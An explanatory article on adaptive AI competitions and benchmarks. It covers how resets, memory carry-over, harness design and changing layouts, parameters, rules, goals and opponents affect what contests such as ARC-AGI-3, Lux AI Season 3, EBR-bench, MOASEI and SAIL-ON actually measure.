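# Adaptive AI competitions: how contests with resets and changing conditions test adaptability

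## What an adaptive AI competition is

An adaptive AI competition is a contest of several rounds in which conditions change and the organiser judges entrants on how well they cope. The organiser may redraw the map, alter a rule, swap the opponent or replace the goal. Between rounds, the organiser also resets part of the contest, such as the state of the game or the entrant's memory, and keeps the rest. An entrant is the whole system that competes. It can be a submitted program, or an AI model together with its harness, the software that passes the model observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Researchers also run this format without prizes or opponents, usually calling it a "benchmark", and much of the evidence about adaptive competitions comes from those runs.

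The older way to test AI systems is with a fixed test set. A researcher collects thousands of questions with known answers, runs every system on them and counts the correct responses. The ImageNet challenge in image recognition worked this way. Developers know what kind of question to expect, because they have usually trained their systems on many examples of it, and nothing a system learns from one test question helps it answer the next. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits such tests with much of the field's progress because everyone gets the same questions, anyone can repeat the test, and running it costs little.

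Either format can use the same tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) selects tasks that share an environment from existing benchmarks and puts them in a sequence. An agent built on a large language model attempts a task and gets a reward and written feedback, such as how many tests its code passed. It may then change its notes or its weights (the numbers set during training) before it continues. Only the first batch of attempts at each task counts towards the score, so adapting raises the score only if something from the earlier tasks helps with the next one.

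ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented example of the adaptive format. It is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, in which an entrant has to apply what it learns on one level to the next. In Google's Kaggle Game Arena, commercial models play chess and other games against each other, so the changing condition is the opponent.

### Why organisers left fixed test sets

One reason was that models could memorise test items. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that announced Kaggle Game Arena, says that when a model has trained on internet data, it can be hard to know whether it is solving a problem or remembering the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series, scored entrants on private puzzles, but believes that overfitting still occurred on both tests before ARC-AGI-3. Overfitting here means gaining points by preparing for a contest's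 particular tasks or format without getting better at new ones. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a puzzle, used the series' own number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name ARC-AGI. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how many points that familiarity was worth. A developer can prepare a model this way without seeing the private puzzles, by having a model generate millions of similar ones, solve them and check the solutions, and then training on the reasoning.

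Fixed tests also become less useful as scores approach 100%, because they stop separating good systems from better ones. The Decoder, a news site about AI, described the first two ARC-AGI tests as saturated when the third came out. An adaptive format does not prevent this for long. The best score at ARC-AGI-3's launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, and by 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

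The systems had changed as well. Companies now sell agents, which are models that take many actions in a row, and a list of separate questions cannot show what happens when an early mistake stays in the workspace. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) had coding agents work through successive rounds in one persistent workspace. The pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. Much of the fall came from what the agents had left behind in earlier rounds. Harder late rounds do not explain most of it, because a separate single-round measure stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8.

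### Skill, generalisation, adaptability and robustness

People praise AI systems as "adaptive" for at least four different properties, and a contest can reward one of them while its organiser thinks it rewards another.

Skill is how well an entrant performs a task it has had the chance to prepare for. Chollet objects to skill as a measure because developers can use enough training data or built-in knowledge to push a system to almost any level on a given task, and the level then reflects the preparation. He accepts measuring skill when the task, exactly as specified, is all anyone wants from the system.

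Generalisation is doing well on new cases without further learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a strict version, in which the rewards or the workings of the environment change and the agent has to cope in its first episode, without practice. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer, because a developer who foresees a case can write the answer into the program.

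Adaptability is how quickly and fully performance recovers or improves after a condition shift, which is a change that the organiser or the world makes to the map, rules, parameters, goal or opponents. Measuring it requires at least two scores, taken at different times. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides adaptability into two kinds: across tasks, an entrant reuses or recombines an idea from one problem on another, and within a task, it gives up a hypothesis when new evidence contradicts it. A system may do either without the other. For example, it may reuse a useful idea across games but fail to drop it in a game where it doesn't work.

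*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a real case of skill rising without adaptability. Models played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook and a card database, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and told them to maximise their score on the last fifth of the playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch AI saw very little sign of any model learning from its own games, though it says a better harness might bring out more learning. Three months later, on 7 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI now bans. A perfect score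 doesn't show whether a model learned from playing, since a model that spotted such a card in the database before its first game could score just as well.

Robustness is how well performance holds up across conditions, including the worst ones, and an entrant can be robust without adapting. *GRAM* (2024), a paper on controlling robots, compares the two. A controller that identifies the current conditions and adjusts to them performs best, but it does so reliably only within the range of conditions covered in training. One trained for robustness can handle conditions outside that range, but it moves too cautiously in ordinary ones.

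These terms overlap in the literature. Chollet uses "robustness" to mean handling new examples of a known task, which is a narrow kind of generalisation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) tests robustness on unseen variations and describes the result as a capacity to generalise. Two contests that both report "robustness" may therefore have measured different things.

### A toy contest

Suppose that two entrants, A and B, play five rounds of a game and the organiser changes the rules after round three.

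| Entrant | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 (new rules) | Round 5 (new rules) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 45 | 325 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 315 |

A wins by ten points, 325 to 315, because it led 240 to 195 before the rules changed. After the change, B outscored A 120 to 85. A's score fell from 80 to 40 in the first round under the new rules and rose to 45 in the next, while B's fell from 70 to 50 and then returned to 70.

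The four properties appear in different columns of the table. Rounds one to three show skill at the known game, where A is clearly better. Round four, the first under the new rules, comes closest to measuring generalisation, provided that neither entrant learns much within the round, and B leads it by 50 to 40. Adaptability shows in the gain from round four to round five, which is 20 points for B and 5 for A. The worst round is a crude measure of robustness, and B's worst score is 50 against A's 40. A wins the prize although it leads on only one of the four properties.

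That may be reasonable if rules seldom change in the setting the organiser cares about, because three rounds of excellent play should then count for a lot. But the result depends on the timetable. If there were a sixth round in which both entrants repeated their fifth-round scores, B would win by 385 to 370. Scoring only recovery would not solve the problem, because an entrant that scored 20, 20, 20, 10 and 20 would have recovered completely without ever playing well. The organiser has to decide what the contest is measuring before anyone plays, and then choose the timetable and the score to fit.

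Something close to this happens on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which runs systems through sequences of related tasks. The leaderboard lists average reward and average gain in separate columns and ranks by reward. GPT-5.4 is second, with a reward of 0.189 and a gain of 0.189. Claude Code, a coding harness, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, is third, with a reward of 0.185 and a gain of 0.241. Sorting by gain would reverse their order. Snorkel AI reports both measures, but the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) finds that several prominent agent benchmarks typically report only the end result, which makes it impossible to tell what kind of adaptation, if any, produced an improvement.

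### The working parts

Every adaptive AI competition has a task pool, a reset rule, a condition shift, a score, a ranking and a way to enforce the rules. *The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) describes a small contest for a university course in which all six parts are easy to see. Othello is a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own.

The task pool consists of Othello boards, some public, for development, and some private. The private boards are held-out tasks, which the organiser keeps secret until the entrants face them. They also introduce the condition shift. A board may be larger or smaller than usual or have blocked squares, captures may follow a different rule that nobody announces, and on some boards the player with the fewest discs wins. The entrant has about 60 seconds to analyse each board, when it can look up legal moves and simulate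 their results, and must then submit a strategy for that board. The reset rule determines what returns to its starting condition between rounds and what the entrant keeps, which is called the carry-over. Here, the entrant gets a new analysis period and submits a new strategy for each board, but it may use logs of earlier games on the public boards.

Kim's score is a weighted mix of playing strength, speed of adaptation, use of time, the drop in performance from public to private boards, and consistency across varied boards. For the ranking, every strategy plays every other as both Black and White, along with some built-in opponents. Kim enforces the rules mainly with a sandbox, which isolates the submitted code, and strict time limits. A system that overruns its analysis time has no strategy to enter, and a strategy that uses more than about ten seconds over a game forfeits. Kim reports only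 pilot results, in which fixed strategies dropped more on the private boards than adaptive ones did, and entrants found subtle rule changes harder than changes to the shape of the board.

### Submitted agents and commercial models

In one kind of event, such as Kim's, competitors submit an agent and the organiser runs it on machines it controls. ARC Prize 2026 does this on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Kaggle reruns each agent on a hidden set of games with the internet switched off, which rules out any agent that calls GPT or Claude. ARC Prize also requires competitors to publish their code before they receive an official private score. These rules keep the games secret and hold everyone to the same hardware limits, but they exclude the strongest models. In June 2026 the contest's first interim prize went to Tufa Labs for "The Duck", which ARC Prize describes as a small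 open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

In the other kind of event, the organiser calls commercial models over an API, a connection through which its software sends the model an observation and receives a move. The model stays on its developer's servers, so the organiser cannot inspect it and has to send test material to those servers. ARC Prize therefore keeps two private sets of 55 games each. It uses a "semi-private" set for models behind an API, accepting a small risk of leaks, and guards the other for the Kaggle contest. Scores from the two kinds of event should not be compared as if they came from the same test.

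A competition between commercial models also tests their harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the history when it grew long. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with this harness. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score and chose which game to show, but these two settings changed only what the model could remember while it played.

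## Rounds, resets and what an entrant may remember

A round is one scored stretch of play, after which the organiser resets or changes something. What the rounds measure depends on which parts of the contest return to their starting condition and which carry over, so two adaptive competitions with ten rounds each can measure different things.

### Six layers of a reset

An organiser can reset six layers separately, and three of them belong to the contest: the game state, the rules and the opponent. The game state is the current position, such as where the pieces stand and who is ahead. The rules include hidden parameters, which are numbers the organiser keeps secret that affect play, such as how much energy a move uses. The organiser may keep the opponent as it is, erase what it has learned, or replace it.

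The remaining layers belong to the entrant. A language model has three: its context, which is the text available to it when it chooses a move; its notes and code, which the harness stores in files outside the context; and its weights. Commercial models normally play with fixed weights, so anything they learn during a contest must be stored in the context or the files. Submitted programs can also change their weights during a contest. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, programs that kept training during the test reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize contest.

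A guessing game shows how the layers interact. A prize sits behind one of eight doors, and an entrant opens doors one at a time until it finds the prize. With no information, it needs 4.5 openings on average. Suppose the prize stays behind the same door in every round. If the organiser wipes the entrant's memory after each round, the entrant still averages 4.5 openings per round, and its scores over ten rounds differ only by luck. If the entrant keeps its memory, it needs 4.5 openings on average in round one and only one in each later round.

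Now suppose the organiser moves the prize to a different door after round five. An entrant with memory opens the old door first, finds nothing and needs four more openings on average, for a total of five. An entrant without memory still needs 4.5. Memory therefore adds half an opening on average in round six, but becomes useful again in round seven. If the organiser drew a new door at random every round, memory would make no difference.

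Real contests combine the layers in the same way:

| Rules and hidden parameters | Entrant's memory | What repeated rounds measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | Wiped | Consistency across identical attempts |
| Stay the same | Kept | Learning of this particular game |
| Change every round | Wiped | Generalisation, and robustness if the worst rounds count |
| Change every round | Kept | Learning of whatever the conditions have in common, such as how to explore |
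| Change partway through | Kept | Adaptability |

The table assumes that the game state resets each round. If it persists, a strong first round can put an entrant in a better position and raise its later scores even if it has learned nothing. In EvoCode-Bench, the agents' own leftover work instead lowered their scores in later rounds. An entrant that faces the same opponent each round can also learn that opponent's habits. If the opponent is learning too, a flat win rate may only mean that both sides improved equally.

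### Levels in ARC-AGI-3

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels and several mechanics. The first level is an easy tutorial that random play occasionally clears, and later levels require the player to combine mechanics introduced earlier. Each new level changes the position but keeps the mechanics, so an entrant that forgot them would have to rediscover them in a harder puzzle.

An entrant can also choose to restart. According to ARC Prize's documentation, a reset command returns the current level to its start if the entrant has already acted on that level, and otherwise returns the whole game to its start. Two resets in a row therefore always produce a fresh game. The command resets only the game state, so an entrant that loses to a trap can still remember it after restarting if its harness has kept the information. The official test limits experimentation by stopping an entrant that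 uses five times as many actions on a level as the median human.

Little of this knowledge should help in the next game. The designers looked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. An entrant might still pick up a general habit that helps across games, such as trying every control before making a plan.

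ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning from level to level, but the scores on successive levels do not directly measure that learning. Later levels are harder, so an entrant that learns well may still do worse on level five than on level one. An entrant that gets stuck on level two never shows whether it would have applied earlier lessons to level three.

### Matches in Lux AI Season 3

The third season of the Lux AI Challenge, a series of programming contests on Kaggle, was built around the same idea but had two teams play against each other. It ran as a competition of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. In *Lux AI Season 3*, Tao, Kumar and colleagues say they wanted a format in which the strongest agents might play "suboptimally" at first to explore, then easily win the rest of the series.

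The Lux AI Challenge's *Lux AI Season 3 Specs* describes a game in which two teams control ships on a 24-by-24 grid, and each team sees only what its own ships can see. A game consists of five matches of 100 time steps each. At the start of a game, the software draws a map and a set of parameters. It doesn't reveal most of the parameters, and they all stay the same for the five matches. For example, moving a ship uses between 1 and 5 units of energy, depending on the game, and ending a turn in a nebula drains 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 25 units. Since ships start with 100 units, a nebula may be harmless in one game and take a quarter of a new ship's energy in the next.

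Each match also begins with the map as the previous match left it. Teams score points by placing ships on certain tiles in the five-by-five area around objects called relics. These tiles are never visible, so a team has to find them by moving ships around and watching its points. A team that remembers the tiles can send its ships straight there in the next match.

Memory alone is not enough, however, because new relics can appear as late as match three. The software chooses whether to add relics in only the first match, the first two or the first three. In each of those matches, it adds one relic to each half of the map at some point in the first 50 steps. A team that relied entirely on its map from match one could miss relics added in match two or three.

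The team that wins the most matches wins the game, and the margin of each win doesn't matter, so a team can lose two matches while it explores and still win the game three to two. The Lux AI Challenge recommends exploring more in the first match or two.

Competitors could prepare for all of this because the organisers published the parameter ranges and supplied a simulator fast enough for training on a single graphics processor. The ranges allow about 145 million combinations, before counting the different maps, so no agent could have practised on all of them. But an agent could learn in advance how to tell a harmless nebula from a harmful one. During a game, it would then only have to learn which of the possible games it was playing. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning beforehand how to learn quickly.

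A win still doesn't prove that the winner learned anything between matches, because an agent with much better tactics could win all five with no memory of the earlier ones. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) goes further and claims that existing learning agents for the Lux series ignore the structure of the game, treat each match independently or fall back on improvised rules. The paper proposes an agent with two memories, a fast one for the current match and a slow one that carries information about the hidden parameters between matches. The claim helps the case for the paper's own design, but it is plausible because the rules reward winning matches whether or not an agent uses memory.

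### Playthroughs in EBR-bench

EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test with the board game Earthborne Rangers, isolates learning more cleanly because the game has no opponent, the rules never change, and every playthrough starts from the beginning. A playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story, has 21 possible objectives, and takes an experienced human two to four hours.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the harness compacts the model's context, replacing a long history with a shorter summary, when it reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This happens several times within a single playthrough. By the tenth playthrough, the context contains only those details of the first that survived a long series of summaries, though the model may also have saved some in its notes directory.

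The scores at the July 2026 launch were low as well as flat. An experienced human had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any model. Part of the gap came from fatigue, the game's form of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI found that an expert took about 0.6 fatigue per turn and random play took 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. As a result, the expert could play for about 15 turns a day, and the models for fewer than eight.

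The models also used their practice poorly. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Although the models could use most playthroughs to experiment, each chose the same type of deck in at least half of them. This can limit how useful a notes directory is, because a model can't record results for decks it hasn't tried.

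To see what better notes might achieve, Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice. They gained between 2 and 3.5 objectives but remained far below the expert. A more detailed guide that Epoch AI wrote later had a larger effect. The models evidently had trouble both discovering good strategies and carrying them out.

Flat scores were suggestive, but Epoch AI had no comparison with a model that had not practised until it added one on 27 July. In one condition, the model gets 10 or 18 playthroughs and knows that only the last two count. In the other, it gets two and is told to score as high as possible immediately. Epoch AI takes the better of the final two scores in each condition and calls the difference the learning score. Luck inflates the better of two scores, but it does so in both conditions, so most of the inflation should cancel out.

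At first, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better note-taking. These results revise the July conclusion that models don't learn from playing, though the gain of five may not be typical of other settings.

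Notes can also do harm. Generality Labs, an auditing firm that Epoch AI hired, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it regards keeping one's notes in order as part of the ability it wants to measure. It concedes that models could probably learn more with better support than the test shows.

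The compaction setting also affected scores. In August, Epoch AI compared the limit of 250,000 tokens with one near each model's maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the lower limit, a difference of almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. No single limit suits every model, so an organiser that picks one for all of them may change the ranking.

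### What the harness erases

OpenAI's July 2026 experiment with ARC-AGI-3 shows how large such effects can be. GPT-5.6 Sol produces private reasoning before each move, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after the move, even though the organiser had reset nothing in the game. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that accompanied them, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

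OpenAI instead used a harness that kept the model's reasoning and compacted long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with this harness, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

The 38.3% should be compared with 13.3%, since both scores come from the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize deliberately made harder. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would suggest that memory multiplied the score by almost five, when the like-for-like increase is slightly less than threefold. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, has the same problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, so comparing that score with Sol's 38.3% doesn't establish which model is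 better.

ARC Prize initially responded that official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet then ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every API user and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He says letting each provider use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if the organiser clearly reports the settings and the cost.

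Schema is the kind of harness that Chollet's distinction is meant to separate from ordinary API settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes each game's mechanics as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan, so the entrant carries forward working code instead of a summary. The paper reports about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and it cannot be attributed to memory alone because the procedure reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the higher score.

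By September, ARC Prize was testing GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and reporting both results. Its Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep during a game. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games, which makes this a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% still differ in one other respect, because Astra was using its maximum reasoning effort for the first and a lower setting for the second. A comparison at equal effort looks like this:

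| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With its private reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. Under the Standard harness, which kept only its visible notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning must work the game out again before each move, and more effort helps it do that. This explanation is incomplete, because Astra did better under the Standard harness with no extra reasoning than with a little. The Standard runs also cost more at every effort level.

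Whether the Standard score is unfair depends on whether a model should have to write down what it needs to remember. ARC-AGI-3's system prompt tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can save a conclusion by including it in the reply. Astra did this in shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI objects that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so the official setup doesn't reflect how customers normally use them. The Standard score is more useful for comparing how well models manage with the same visible notes, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to the performance a customer would get, at least in games like these.

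When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that even its preferred memory method, compaction, can drop details each time it runs, such as why an earlier fix to a program failed. It introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier contexts instead. A contest that allowed this feature would be testing another combination of model and memory.

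### Measuring the learning effect

Running the same entrant twice, once with its memory kept and once with its memory wiped before each round, separates learning from everything else. The learning effect in a given round is the average score with memory minus the average score without it. The two averages should match in round one, when the entrant has no memories to wipe, and a gap there means that something else differs between the runs. In the door game, where fewer openings are better, an entrant with memory needs 3.5 fewer openings in each of rounds two to five, half an opening more in round six and 3.5 fewer again in round seven.

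Everything except memory has to stay the same, including the model version, reasoning effort, tools and order of the rounds. A language model's scores vary from run to run, so one pair of runs is not enough. Epoch AI now uses five runs for each published EBR-bench score. Humans cannot take this test, because nobody can make a player forget the first eight playthroughs. Epoch AI therefore compared people's last two playthroughs with their first two, but warns that this may exaggerate human learning, because the players knew the early ones didn't count.

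The organiser also has to wipe the memory at the right moment. Astra's two harnesses differed in what they kept after every action, so the gap between them reflects both learning a mechanic on one level for use on the next and keeping track of a plan within a level. To isolate the learning between levels, ARC Prize could let the entrant remember everything within a level and clear its memory only when a new level begins. For Lux, an organiser could restart one copy of an agent before every match, leave another copy running, and compare how often each wins match five against the same opponents.

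A complete memory wipe isn't always practical. Epoch AI decided against switching off notes and compaction in EBR-bench because models need them to finish even one playthrough. Instead, it removes most of the practice by limiting some runs to two playthroughs. These runs also use different instructions, because a model with only two attempts has no reason to explore. The learning score therefore measures the value of the whole practice period, not just the notes.

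A learning effect near zero can mean that an entrant failed to learn or that it had nothing left to learn. A model that achieves all 21 objectives on its first attempt cannot improve on its second. The organiser should therefore publish the entrant's score without memory next to the learning effect.

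## How the conditions are changed

An organiser can change the layout, a numerical parameter, a rule, the goal or who is taking part. Each kind of change makes an entrant relearn something different, and each leaves a different way to score well without adapting during the contest.

### Layout

When an organiser moves walls, starting positions or targets, an entrant has to locate them and find a new route, but its knowledge of how objects behave still applies.

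AI-Olympics, a series of contests on the online platform Jidi between 2021 and 2023, changed the maze layout in its Running event. *AI-Olympics* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the event as a race between two agents, each of which sees only part of its surroundings and loses control if it runs out of energy. All maps use the same symbols, such as a black line for a wall that slows an agent on contact and a red dashed line for the finish. The event began with two maps. Jidi added two more in each later evaluation round and made the new ones more likely to come up. If all maps had been equally likely, maps from earlier rounds would have made up eight of the ten by the fifth round.

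Competitors can avoid the test of adaptability by training on new maps once they appear. Wang and colleagues saw agents improve on newly introduced maps as the contest went on, and they attribute this to competitors adding those maps to their training data. Agents that improved only after training on a map had mainly learned that map. Wang and colleagues don't distinguish this from better performance on first meeting a map, which would show that agents had learned to generalise. An organiser could do so by scoring each agent only on its first race on each map. Even then, a win wouldn't prove good navigation, because on some maps agents gained an advantage by pushing rivals into walls or blocking them at corners.

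### Numerical parameters

A change in gravity, weight or friction is often invisible. An entrant can notice it only by comparing results with its predictions, and then has to relearn how strong each effect is. The hidden energy costs in Lux AI Season 3 worked this way.

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that adds such changes to standard test environments. AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, hosted a contest based on the toolkit. According to AAMAS's *Competitions*, competitors had to build agents that could detect changes, adapt to them and recover.

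In the toolkit's Frozen Lake environment, an agent has to cross a slippery grid, and the parameter is the probability that a step goes in the intended direction. In one experiment, Keplinger and colleagues changed this probability to 0.4 without telling the agents. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures, earned an average reward of 0.11. ADA-MCTS, a variant that learns about the new conditions as it acts, earned 0.67. RATS, which plans for bad outcomes but was still using the old model of the lake, earned 0.60. The difference between RATS and ADA-MCTS was too small to separate them reliably.

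A cautious policy can therefore survive a parameter change without learning anything about it, because it leaves a wide margin for error. Caution doesn't work everywhere, though. In another environment, where the agent has to cross a bridge, RATS had the lowest average reward of all the methods at the same probability. An organiser who wants to reward adaptability can check whether an entrant's play improves after the shift, since a purely cautious entrant should do about as well in its first game under the new conditions as in its tenth.

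### Rules

After a rule change, the same move can have a different kind of effect. An entrant has to work out the new rule, or at least which moves are now good, and discard strategies that depended on the old rule.

Kim's Othello AI Arena changes both the layout and the rules. Some boards start with the discs in unusual positions, which makes memorised openings useless. One rule change lets captures pass across blocked squares, and another gives extra turns to the player with fewer discs.

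Kim's sample entrant uses its 60 seconds of analysis to play about 3,000 games against itself and record which squares tend to lead to wins. Kim estimates that a person needs three or four games to grasp the rules and play at an intermediate level. In a pilot on one board, a prototype entrant wrote a strategy that beat some fixed strategies but not the best ones.

An entrant could avoid having to adapt if its programmer guessed the rule changes in advance. Kim's sample entrant contains code that looks for particular variants, including the extra-turn rule, so recognising one of them would show the programmer's foresight more than the entrant's ability to learn. Kim suggests limiting the size of entrants and their access to large pre-trained models. An organiser could also reserve some types of rule change for the private boards, so that programmers could not learn about them by practising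 on the public ones.

Some of the measures in Kim's score don't measure what their names suggest. Kim proposes to judge the speed of adaptation from a strategy's first games on a private board. But the entrant writes its strategy before those games begin, so they mostly show how good the strategy is. The generalisation measure can overrate a weak entrant, whose score drops little on the private boards because it was already low. The leaderboard displays win rate most prominently.

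### Goal

When the goal changes, an agent's knowledge of how the world works remains useful, but habits that used to earn points may now lose them.

AI-Olympics tested adaptability with integrated contests, which combined four events in 2022 and six in 2023. The agent that won most of the events won the series. In Running, an agent won by crossing a line, while in Wrestling it had to stay away from one. Jidi shuffled the order of the events so that agents could not memorise it and had to identify each event as it began.

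Wang and colleagues found that many agents still used a separate, prepared strategy for each event. Six events can come in 720 orders, but a competitor needs only six strategies and a way to recognise which event is under way. Shuffling therefore tests whether an agent can recognise the event, and the agent would have to work out a new goal only if the event were unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues suggest adding new events in each round as a future extension.

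If the organiser changes the goal without announcing it, the entrant also needs feedback during play. For example, the aim of a game might change from destroying pigs to destroying wooden blocks. The screen may look the same, so an entrant that doesn't see its score cannot discover the change.

### Who is taking part

Team members, opponents or tasks can also appear or disappear during play. An entrant then has to notice who is available and what needs doing, and divide the work again. The section on changing opponents covers opponents that learn.

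MOASEI, the Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative, has run contests with changing conditions at AAMAS since 2025. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes three tracks. In the wildfire track, firefighting agents can run out of suppressant and must refill, while fires spread to new places. In the cybersecurity track, attackers and defenders lose and regain their network connection. In the ride-sharing track, new passengers appear while drivers are already carrying others.

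Eleven teams registered in 2025 and four submitted agents. The organisers tested each agent on three held-out configurations, in 256 simulation runs. Two teams shared the wildfire prize: the University of Tehran, with a total reward of 11.41, and Markov Mayhem, with 11.36. A simple rule that always fought the smallest fire scored 11.35, and the differences were not statistically significant. The rule took a shortcut by reacting to the fires currently in view, and it did as well as trained neural networks without predicting who would leave or where fires would appear. A third team had used a language model to refine its strategy, and its agent crashed in the configuration with the most comings and goings.

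The 2026 contest added a track in which agents' equipment changed during play, but nobody entered it. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight teams registered but only one, DLC, submitted an agent, for the ride-sharing track. The agent recalculated its routes whenever a new passenger appeared and completed an average of 13.6 trips per run. The best greedy rule, which takes whichever option looks best at the moment, completed 15.4. DLC's passengers waited slightly less but spent almost three times as long in the car.

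DLC won only because the greedy rule, which would have beaten it, was a baseline and wasn't entered in the competition. MOASEI awards points by comparing submitted agents with each other, so its ranking cannot show whether the winner adapted better than a simple rule. Readers can judge that only from the baselines that Patino and colleagues published with the ranking.

### Changes without warning

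In most of these contests, competitors knew what kind of change to expect. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to remove that advantage in SAIL-ON, a programme on novelty that ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* (2025) that the people who built agents had often evaluated them too, so the changes were not really unexpected. DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, and kept the evaluators' plans secret from the builders.

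The programme called a condition shift a "novelty" and sorted novelties into eight categories, which do not correspond one to one with the five kinds used here. In chess, for example, the evaluators could swap the starting positions of the rooks and bishops (layout), make the capturing player also lose a piece (rules) or require a player to capture one piece of each type to win (goal). By the end, every agent had to handle all eight categories in three domains and a separate military one.

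A SAIL-ON trial begins with a run of normal games. The evaluators then introduce a novelty at a point unknown to the agent. A baseline agent that cannot adapt goes through the same kind of trial for comparison. The evaluators repeat the trials many times and vary when the novelty appears.

They then measure detection and recovery separately. A detection counts as correct only if the agent's first report comes after the change. The evaluators record the share of trials with a correct detection, how many games it took, and the share with a false alarm. For recovery, they use two ratios:

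- Reaction performance = the agent's score after the change ÷ the baseline's score before it
- Task improvement = the agent's score after the change ÷ (the agent's score after it + the baseline's score after it)

If the baseline falls from 80 to 40 after a change and the agent scores 60, the agent's reaction performance is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75, and its task improvement is 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 0.6. A task improvement of 0.5 would mean the agent and the baseline did equally well after the change. The evaluators also calculate task improvement for the first and last tenth of the games after the change. An agent that rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has probably adapted, while one that starts at 0.7 and stays there was probably robust to the change.

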